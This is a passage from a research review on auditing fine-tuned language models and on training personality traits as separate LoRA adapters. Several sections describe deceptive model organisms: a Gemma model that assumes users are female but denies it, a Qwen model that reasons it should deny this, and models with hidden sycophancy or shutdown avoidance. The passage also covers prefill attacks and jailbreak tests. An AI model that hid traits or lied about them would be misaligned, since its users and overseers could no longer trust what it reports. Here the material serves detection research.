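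$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t}\log P_{M_i \oplus A}\big(y_{i,t} \mid q_i, y_{i,<t}\big)$$

The symbol ⊕ means that the adapter is attached to the model. All n models use the same adapter, so it can't memorise one answer. It has to learn to put into words whatever is different about each model.

The team trained the adapter on 4,660 models and tested it on another 100. For Qwen3-4B, its descriptions of the test models' hidden topics averaged 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the truth. Without the secret trigger code, asking the models directly scored 1.21, and guessing from their answers to 20 questions scored 1.38. With the code, the 20 questions worked about as well as the adapter, so the adapter's advantage is that it works without the code. The adapter also worked on models with kinds of trigger absent from its training and, less well, on Qwen models in which training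 had changed all the weights.

The adapters work on a very narrow range of tasks. A second adapter learned to summarise the news story on which a model had trained, and scored 4.22 on that task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on news and the news adapter scored 1.22 on topics, close to the scores for simply asking the model. Adapters trained to report the secret code instead of the topic failed on all 100 test models for each of five base models. Goel and colleagues compare this to a program that outputs "yes" only for one password. Anyone who reads the program can see that "yes" is a possible output, but finding the password may be far harder.

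They attribute the poor transfer to a lack of variety in the training models. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) takes a similar approach with more varied behaviours, including models that answer maths questions correctly only when given a password. An adapter still needs examples of the kinds of change it might have to report, and nobody has a labelled collection of the unintended changes in commercial models.

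### The model that assumed its users were women

The clearest failure involves a version of Gemma 2 9B made for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), by Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues. The model gives answers that suit a female user, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. In the original study, an LLM auditor tried to guess this secret. Prefill attacks, in which the researcher writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model continue, helped the auditor most. So an auditor can extract the secret from text, at least if it knows that there is one.

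Kempf and colleagues compared the model with the original Gemma without such a hint. Neither of their pipelines, which look for differences in answers to 1,000 real chatbot prompts, found the assumption. They found these differences instead:

| Pipeline | Difference | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | The fine-tuned model's answers are much shorter | 97.3% | 83.0% |
| Language model | It repeats phrases and ideas | 94.1% | 13.6% |
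| Language model | It invents confident, specific details | 72.0% | 26.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | The original explains things in a more structured way | 97.9% | 86.8% |
| Sparse autoencoder | The fine-tuned model repeats itself or writes nonsense | 88.6% | 7.0% |

Google DeepMind's agents, which write their own prompts, also missed the assumption. They reported that the fine-tuned model answered in a single plain paragraph, gave puzzle solutions without showing its working, and left code unformatted even when told to format it. It also stopped reminding users that it was an AI before offering help in safety-critical situations. The team checked several of these findings by hand, and they seemed true.

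The last of these findings, that the model offers support without a disclaimer, is more likely to be another effect of short answers than a change of character, because the model also left out headings, explanations and working. Viewed alone, the missing disclaimer might make the model seem warmer or less cautious.

### Why the assumption seldom showed

Kempf and colleagues first checked that the training had worked. When asked what to wear to a wedding, the model assumed the user was a woman. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how likely each of the 1,000 chatbot prompts was to bring out such an assumption. Only 57 were well suited to doing so.

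They sampled 200 answers to each of those 57 prompts from both models. Two LLM judges found that fewer than 7% of the answers from either model assumed a female user. The rate was, if anything, higher for the original model, but the difference was not significant. A larger check on 513 suitable prompts, selected from nearly 20,000, gave the same result.

In the first comparison, each model answered each prompt only once. At a rate of 7% on the 57 suitable prompts, the trained model would show the behaviour in about four of its 1,000 answers, and the original model would show it in about as many. No method based on those answers could have found the trained-in difference, because the answers hardly contained it.

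The judges were also unreliable. Two answers about packing for Morocco recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled only the first as assuming a female user. When asked about staying safe in Morocco, the model did address the reader as a woman, but in only 30% of its answers.

Google DeepMind blames the model organism rather than the agents. The team suspects that training slightly damages many such models and that the damage is more noticeable than the intended behaviour. This seems right for the text pipelines. A model that assumes its users are women no more often than the original does, on hundreds of suitable prompts, barely has the trait it is supposed to have. It would fail the first of the five tests, which requires a difference to hold on unseen prompts.

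The agents' failure is harder to excuse, because they could have asked what to wear to a wedding and the answer would have revealed the behaviour. A commercial update also changes many things at once, so an agent that stops at the most noticeable difference will miss the others there too. One remedy would be to tell the agent which differences it has already found and ask it for another. Kempf and colleagues suggest choosing prompts more likely to bring out the behaviour, but that requires suspecting what the behaviour might be.

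### Whether activations could have helped

Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption. This is reasonable because, if every training example assumes a female user, the assumption is the kind of constant signal that Minder and colleagues found on unrelated text. Averaging the activation differences might then bring out words such as "she" or "woman", even though the model's answers to ordinary prompts rarely show the assumption. The average would also contain whatever made the model's answers shorter and poorer, and it is hard to say which signal would be easier to read.

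Minder and colleagues didn't include this model among their 33. The nearest evidence comes from the six models with a secret word, which Cywiński's team had also designed to hide something. Agents that saw only text did very well on those six, because the models' responses made it clear that they were playing a guessing game. The results therefore don't show whether activations can reveal hidden behaviour that text doesn't.

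*Activation Oracles* (2025) comes closer to a direct test. It trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. In one test, the researcher asks the target model what gender it has on file for the user, then asks the oracle to answer with only "Male" or "Female". Guessing would be right half the time, and the question already names gender, which an investigator would have to discover. A good score would confirm a suspicion about gender, but it would not show that the oracle's answers could have led an investigator to suspect it.

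Auditors may not need to read activations for newer models. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a version of Qwen 3.6 27B with the same secret. The model writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female and should deny it, and then does so in its answer. An auditor who could read the reasoning would find the secret as soon as gender came up. Google DeepMind's agents see only the final answers, so they would miss this evidence.

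### Recovering a topic and recovering a trait

Most of these successes recover the topic of the training. "Cake" and "Kotlin" are topics, and Goel and colleagues define each of their hidden "personas" by a favourite topic. Knowing the topic helps to find undisclosed training data or a hidden trigger's effect, but it is little help in judging a model's character. Two models fine-tuned on medical questions would both produce medical words, even if one gave careful advice and the other gave dangerous advice.

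A topic is also easier to recover because it has its own vocabulary, which appears constantly in narrow training data. Sycophancy has no comparable vocabulary. A sycophantic answer about tax consists mostly of words about tax, and agreeing with a mistaken user may take no special words. If the training examples covered many subjects and shared only their flattery, the flattery might become the constant signal, but Minder's 33 models include no test of this.

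Some results do go beyond the topic of the training text. The cat-loving model had trained only on lists of numbers, but "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the ten most probable tokens from its activation difference, though all three had low probabilities. The agent worked out that the model loved cats without prompting it further. For the model trained on risky financial advice, the agent correctly reported that it recommended extreme behaviour even outside finance. This is close to describing a trait, but the steered answers may have exaggerated how far the behaviour spread, because the researchers added the financial signal to every answer.

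Diff Mining produced two similarly suggestive results. When Kocher and colleagues applied it to a model that Maiya and colleagues had trained to love mathematics, the top tokens were words for mathematics in many languages. These tokens identify the subject but not the model's attitude towards it, since a model trained to hate mathematics would probably use the same words. In a Llama model trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". These words aren't tied to a particular subject, so they come closer to describing a manner. A cautious character or a habit of thinking aloud would explain them equally well.

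*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests for traits directly. It uses five models that show sycophancy, impulsivity, laziness, failure to mention risks or avoidance of shutdown, but only in narrow circumstances. Each has a control model without the hidden behaviour. The researchers fine-tune both models on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, but allow only a small share of the weights to change, typically 5%. A model that already has the tendency should need less change to show it everywhere. In all five cases, the model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its control after this fine-tuning.

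The control models make this better evidence of a trait than a list of words would be. The evidence would be more convincing if the sycophantic model learned laziness no faster than its control did, since a model that had become easier to retrain would pick up any new behaviour quickly. The gap was usually widest when the researchers allowed 3% to 10% of the weights to change, but for laziness it was widest at 10% to 50%.

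Like a persona vector, the test works only for a trait someone has already named, because the researchers have to write the 450 examples.

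## Personality traits trained as separate weight changes

Researchers can also train a model to have a chosen personality trait and store the change as an adapter. The models with and without the adapter are then supposed to differ only in that trait, so comparing them is the most direct test of whether a weight difference can isolate a trait.

### Open Character Training

Developers call the deliberate shaping of a model's persona character training. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* (2026), it uses no new algorithms, and public research had largely left it unexplored as of mid-2026. Maiya and colleagues, who devised the ranking of trait words described earlier, published the first open recipe. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B each of 11 personas, from "humorous" to "misaligned", in three stages:

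1. They wrote a constitution for the persona, a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous one includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. A teacher model, GLM-4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The student (the model in training) answered the same prompts without it. The student then trained to prefer the teacher's answers to its own.
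3. The student wrote 10,000 reflections on its new character, such as a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. It then trained on these texts.

The second stage uses direct preference optimisation. Write y⁺ for the teacher's answer to prompt x, y⁻ for the student's own answer, π₀ for the student before training and π_θ for the student during it. The main part of the training loss is

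$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. At the start the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of y⁺ by 5 and lowers that of y⁻ by 5, the bracket is 10 and the loss falls to 0.31.

This loss rewards anything that distinguishes the teacher's answers from the student's. The teacher, GLM, is a different model from the student, so the student learns some of GLM's habits along with the persona.

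Training changed the models' manner more than their decisions. When a user asked where to buy steroids, every version of Llama in the published example declined, but the sarcastic one joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one talked about rivers carving stone. Prompts designed to break role-play were also less effective against the trained personas than against personas created with a system prompt or by steering.

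The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after it. Successful persona training would have this effect, but so might copying the same teacher, as all three models did. That teacher, GLM-4.5 Air, was also the judge.

### Ten adapters for five traits

Luke Baines and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Cartography*, modified this recipe to train ten adapters, one to raise and one to lower each of the Big Five traits. They used six models of 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, though only Llama 3.1 8B went through nearly all the tests. Each constitution describes a character who is high or low on one trait, with the other four held constant.

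Baines and colleagues' main change was to have the teacher, GLM, write both answers in each pair, so that its general habits appear on both sides and largely cancel out. They found that this gave cleaner weight changes with less correlation between traits.

The traits were measured with TRAIT, a multiple-choice questionnaire that tests how the model describes itself, and with LLM judges that score the trait in the model's writing from −4 to 4. Each of the ten adapters moved its own trait in the intended direction and affected the other traits less, with little or no loss on tests of knowledge and maths. The agreement between the questionnaire and the judges is less reassuring than it would be for an ordinary model, because the recipe trains the model's self-description as well as its behaviour.

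An informal replication, *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* (2026), gives detailed figures for a different model, Qwen3.5-4B. It used the constitutions from *Persona Cartography* but left out the training on reflections and conversations. The table shows the change in a judge's score as a percentage of the room left on a scale of 1 to 7, so a rise from 4 to 5.5 would be +50. Bold figures show each adapter's effect on its own trait. Emotional stability is the reverse of neuroticism.

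| Adapter trained for | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Emotional stability | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher extraversion | **+64** | +39 | −35 | −12 | −28 |
| Lower extraversion | **−21** | −4 | −9 | +27 | −6 |
| Higher agreeableness | +7 | **+60** | −26 | +19 | −27 |
| Lower agreeableness | −11 | **−36** | −10 | +1 | −10 |
| Higher conscientiousness | −4 | −5 | **+35** | +8 | −8 |
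| Lower conscientiousness | −20 | −7 | **−48** | −33 | −27 |
| Lower neuroticism | −7 | −8 | −6 | **+10** | −15 |
| Higher neuroticism | −12 | 0 | −22 | **−26** | −16 |
| Higher openness | −7 | −6 | −35 | −13 | **+68** |
| Lower openness | −4 | −16 | −13 | −5 | **−23** |

Every adapter moved its own trait in the intended direction, and eight of the ten moved it more than any other trait. Each figure comes from one adapter's answers to 24 prompts, so the small ones may be noise.

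The percentages also make some adapters look more selective than they are. Measured in points, the openness adapter lowered conscientiousness more than it raised openness. The original model already scored 5.57 for openness, leaving less room to rise, so +68% is a gain of only about 1.0 point. It scored 5.59 for conscientiousness, with much more room to fall, so −35% is a drop of about 1.6 points.

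### Scaling, inverting and adding

A LoRA adapter stores its change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, ΔW = sBA, where s is a fixed multiplier. At rank 64, the setting used here, a change to a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights takes about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The adapters can then be combined by ordinary arithmetic:

$$W = W_0 + \sum_k c_k\,\Delta W_k$$

W₀ is the original matrix, ΔW_k is the change for trait k, and c_k sets the strength of that change. If a single weight is 0.50, the openness adapter adds 0.04 and the neuroticism adapter adds −0.01, then setting c_k to 2 for openness and −1 for neuroticism gives 0.50 + 2 × 0.04 − 1 × (−0.01) = 0.59. *Personality Vector* (2025) had earlier done the same with whole models, subtracting the original weights from those of a model fine-tuned for each Big Five trait and adding the scaled difference to other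 models.

Weight changes add exactly, but their effects on behaviour don't necessarily, because a model's layers transform one another's output in non-linear ways. In *Persona Cartography*, each trait mostly rose or fell steadily as the team increased its adapter's strength, and a negative strength reversed the effect. When they combined an adapter for low conscientiousness with one for high extraversion, Llama's scores on those two traits were about the same as with the corresponding adapter alone. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict.

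They call the combinations approximately additive. A follow-up to the replication, the unfinished and unreviewed *Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)* (2026), is less favourable to additivity. Across ten mixtures on Qwen3.5-4B, the median error of the additive prediction was 53% of the predicted change, and 2.5 times what noise in the judge's scores would explain. These mixtures were built differently, from adapters for single adjectives, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, someone adding five trait adapters should probably expect only roughly the character they intended, with some error in the strength of each trait.

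With five adapters on Llama, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, held up until the adapters' strengths added up to about 2. Above that, accuracy was much more likely to drop. Larger models lost less accuracy. The adapters' rank mattered little, and even those reduced to rank 1 still changed the traits strongly.

### Frustration, refusals and long conversations

Gemma 3 27B's responses become increasingly desperate when it can't solve a problem. In one run it wrote "STOP THIS NIGHTMARE AND HELP". Baines and colleagues gave the model impossible problems over eight turns and had a judge score the frustration in its responses. The adapter for high neuroticism increased frustration and the one for low neuroticism reduced it. Inverting either adapter had much the same effect as using the other.

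Lowering agreeableness made Llama more compliant with harmful requests. The altruism in the constitution's definition of agreeableness may explain this, even though the definition also includes compliance. In a separate test with jailbreaks, raising agreeableness reduced harmful compliance, as expected if the trait is responsible for both effects.

Higher agreeableness also made Llama refuse more harmless requests. Adding the adapter for high conscientiousness, which had a negligible effect on such refusals by itself, kept most of the safety benefit and removed most of the unnecessary refusals. The adapters' separate effects don't add up to this result. The two adapters may interact, or the improvement may come from the strengths the team chose for the combination.

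In the last of these tests, the team checked stability by tracking openness through 15-turn conversations with Llama. They chose openness because they guessed that it reflects a willingness to role-play. Openness varied a lot without intervention. A system prompt lowered it at first, but it drifted back to its usual level. Activation capping and the adapter both kept it low throughout, and answers were slightly more coherent with the adapter. The team hadn't matched the strength of the three interventions, so the test shows that the adapter's effect lasts for 15 turns, but not that an adapter is better than a well-tuned cap.

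### The adapter that should have changed nothing

Baines and colleagues also trained a control adapter with the same recipe, using a constitution with instructions not to vary on any of the five traits. If the recipe itself had no effect, this adapter would have left the model's behaviour unchanged.

The control changed the results of several tests, especially the one for frustration. Its most striking effect was on sycophantic apologies, in which the model apologises after a user wrongly disputes its answer. The control changed Llama's rate of these apologies almost as much as the adapter for high agreeableness did.

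The control is therefore the right baseline, just as the copies trained on good advice were the right baseline for persona latents. For example, if the original model apologises 30% of the time, the control 48% and the agreeable model 50%, the trait accounts for only 2 of the 20 percentage points added, and the recipe accounts for the other 18.

One can partly separate the two influences by using both adapters for a trait. Let R be the change that the recipe makes whatever the trait, and T the change that belongs to the trait. If the adapters are exact opposites apart from R, then

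$$\Delta W_{\uparrow} = R + T, \qquad \Delta W_{\downarrow} = R - T, \qquad T = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta W_{\uparrow} - \Delta W_{\downarrow})$$

Inverting the first adapter gives −R − T, which differs from the second by 2R. An inverted adapter and its opposite had similar effects on Gemma's frustration. This might suggest that R is small, but it doesn't rule out an influence from the recipe, because the control changed frustration too.

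In Qwen3.5-4B, both openness adapters lowered conscientiousness, one by 35% and the other by 13%. If effects add, the formula splits these figures into a 24-point drop common to both adapters and a change of only 11 points that depends on the direction of the trait. Every adapter except the one for high conscientiousness lowered conscientiousness, and the same pattern held for openness. The original model scored high on both traits, so almost any change to its weights might lower them.

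It isn't clear what the recipe adds. A constitution that requires the model to be average in everything may itself describe an unusual character, or the training steps may change the model whatever the constitution contains. The draft supports the second explanation. It describes 134 adapters, each trained for one adjective with the recipe of Maiya and colleagues. After the training on reflections and self-conversations, all 134 weight changes shared a direction, which accounted for 15% of each one's squared length.

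Steering the original model along that direction raised the share of answers written in the first person and in character from 0% to 46%. For example, where the model had offered the user a few options for a message, it now began, "I feel a sharp tug in my chest right now". *What the stage-two shared direction does*, from the same project, interprets the direction as an instruction to speak as the character. Every adapter learned this habit of wording, whether its adjective was "warm" or "cold".

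A similar direction in *Persona Cartography* is weaker evidence. The team analysed the ten adapters and the unmodified model as 11 points in weight space and found that the last principal component, the one with the least variation, separated the unmodified model from all ten adapters. They wondered whether this component reflected a bias in the training recipe, but ten perpendicular changes of equal length would give the same result even if they had nothing in common. The direction separating them from their starting point would have one-eleventh of the variance of any other component, so it would come last. When the team moved the adapters along this component to try to improve them, the traits disappeared.

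A control therefore has to use the same training recipe, and one control may not be enough. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) includes a human review of an AI-written paper on personas in weight space. The paper compared its trait directions with random ones, and the reviewer objected that it also needed a model fine-tuned on general instruction data. The random directions controlled for the effect of an arbitrary change to the model, but not for the effect of fine-tuning that doesn't target a trait.

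Comparisons between two commercial releases usually have no control of either kind, and the weight difference includes the effects of every dataset, teacher and training method that changed. Even if the difference reliably makes a model more agreeable, we can't call it an agreeableness vector until we know what the same training would have done without the agreeable examples.

### The same trait in different weights

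Training the same trait twice can produce very different weight changes. The model card for persona-shattering-lasr's *20Feb n+ (neuroticism-increasing) LoRA adapters* compares four adapters for Llama 3.1 8B that differ only in their random seed. Their weight changes had an average cosine similarity of about 0.12, an angle of 83 degrees. The similarity between adapters that raise neuroticism and adapters that lower it was about 0.03, so by weights alone, adapters for the same trait look almost as unrelated as adapters for opposite traits.

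The draft explains that a LoRA adapter starts from random numbers, which largely determine the directions its change can use. In a space of 2,560 dimensions, two random sets of 64 directions overlap by only 64/2,560, or 2.5%. When the author retrained 40 of the adapters from a new random start, each adapter's similarity to its earlier version was about 0.02. But the pattern of similarities among the 40 traits was almost identical in the two sets, with a correlation of 0.997. The relative positions of adapters trained from the same start therefore contain information that a comparison of two adapters trained from different starts would miss.

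That pattern depends on the content of the training data. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in half of each trait's pairs stopped the adapters from forming any groups. With the pairs intact, the adapters formed five groups that only loosely resembled the Big Five. Their agreement with the human factors ranged from 0.41 to 0.68, where 0.85 usually counts as a fair match.

The author also gave the unmodified model each constitution as a system prompt and recorded its activations. Traits that were close together in the weights tended to be close in these activations too (correlation 0.70). This suggests that training and prompting draw on related representations, but both used the same constitutions, so the match may partly reflect the teacher's wording.

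### Four factors from the model's own conversations

The Big Five come from studies of people, and there is no strong reason to think they describe language models best. Baines and colleagues instead looked for factors in a model's own behaviour. They generated 2,500 conversations of 15 turns each between Llama 3.1 8B and a simulated user, using 25 types of user and 100 scenarios. At the end of each conversation, they asked the model 72 questions, each with two possible answers.

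Factor analysis then looks for a few hidden quantities that explain why some answers occur together. It models the answer to question j as

$$x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \lambda_{jk} f_k + \varepsilon_j$$

where f_k is a conversation's score on factor k, λ_jk is how strongly the question depends on that factor, and ε_j is whatever remains. The team found four factors that they could interpret and called them tone, initiative, didacticism (a tendency to lecture) and epistemic caution (care about what one claims to know).

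To test reliability they used Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well a set of questions agrees with itself. It ranged from 0.72 to 0.87, values that psychologists generally find acceptable. Alpha rises with the number of questions, however. For n questions with an average correlation r̄, its standardised form is

$$\alpha = \frac{n\,\bar r}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar r}$$

If each factor had 18 of the 72 questions, average correlations of only 0.13 to 0.27 between questions would produce these alpha values. The team describes the factors as stable within the model, but alpha measures agreement between questions at one time, not whether a score would be the same in the next conversation.

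The factors partly reappeared in other models, and also when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered the questionnaire instead of Llama. The second result suggests that the factors don't come only from how Llama describes itself.

A more basic problem is that all 2,500 conversations came from one set of weights, while the user and the scenario varied. Studies of human personality compare thousands of different people, so their factors describe how people differ. The factors here may describe how Llama adapts to a situation, such as lecturing a beginner and deferring to an expert, more than lasting traits. Running the same questionnaire across many differently trained models would come closer to the human studies.

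The team then trained one adapter to raise initiative, the factor that explained the most variation, and another to lower it. The adapter for raising initiative worked, but the one for lowering it had a weaker and less specific effect. Both reduced epistemic caution, which again looks more like an effect of the training method than of the trait.

### Between the base model and the chat model

All the main adapters were trained on chat models, so they might work only by modifying an existing Assistant persona. To test this, Baines and colleagues attached them to blends of the base and chat weights:

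$$W(\lambda) = W_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}}) + \Delta W_k$$

λ is the fraction of the chat training that remains. At λ = 1 the result is the chat model with its adapter, and at λ = 0 it is the base model with the same adapter. The adapters still worked at λ = 0.25, so they don't need the complete Assistant. Their effect weakened at lower values, but the team measured it with multiple-choice questions, which a model close to its base version may not answer properly whatever its character.

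They also tried the recipe on "talkie", a model trained only on text from before 1930, which therefore contained nothing about AI assistants. The recipe failed until they rewrote the prompts and constitutions in period language and described the model as "a correspondent of the year 1928". Some adapters then clearly worked. When asked how to resist returning to a distracting habit, talkie normally recommended finding a stronger counter-attraction. With the adapter for low conscientiousness at double strength, its whole answer was "by not going back". Other adapters had no clear effect, and the text was less coherent than a modern model's, so the test suggests only that some of these traits can be trained into a model whose original training data didn't cover AI assistants.
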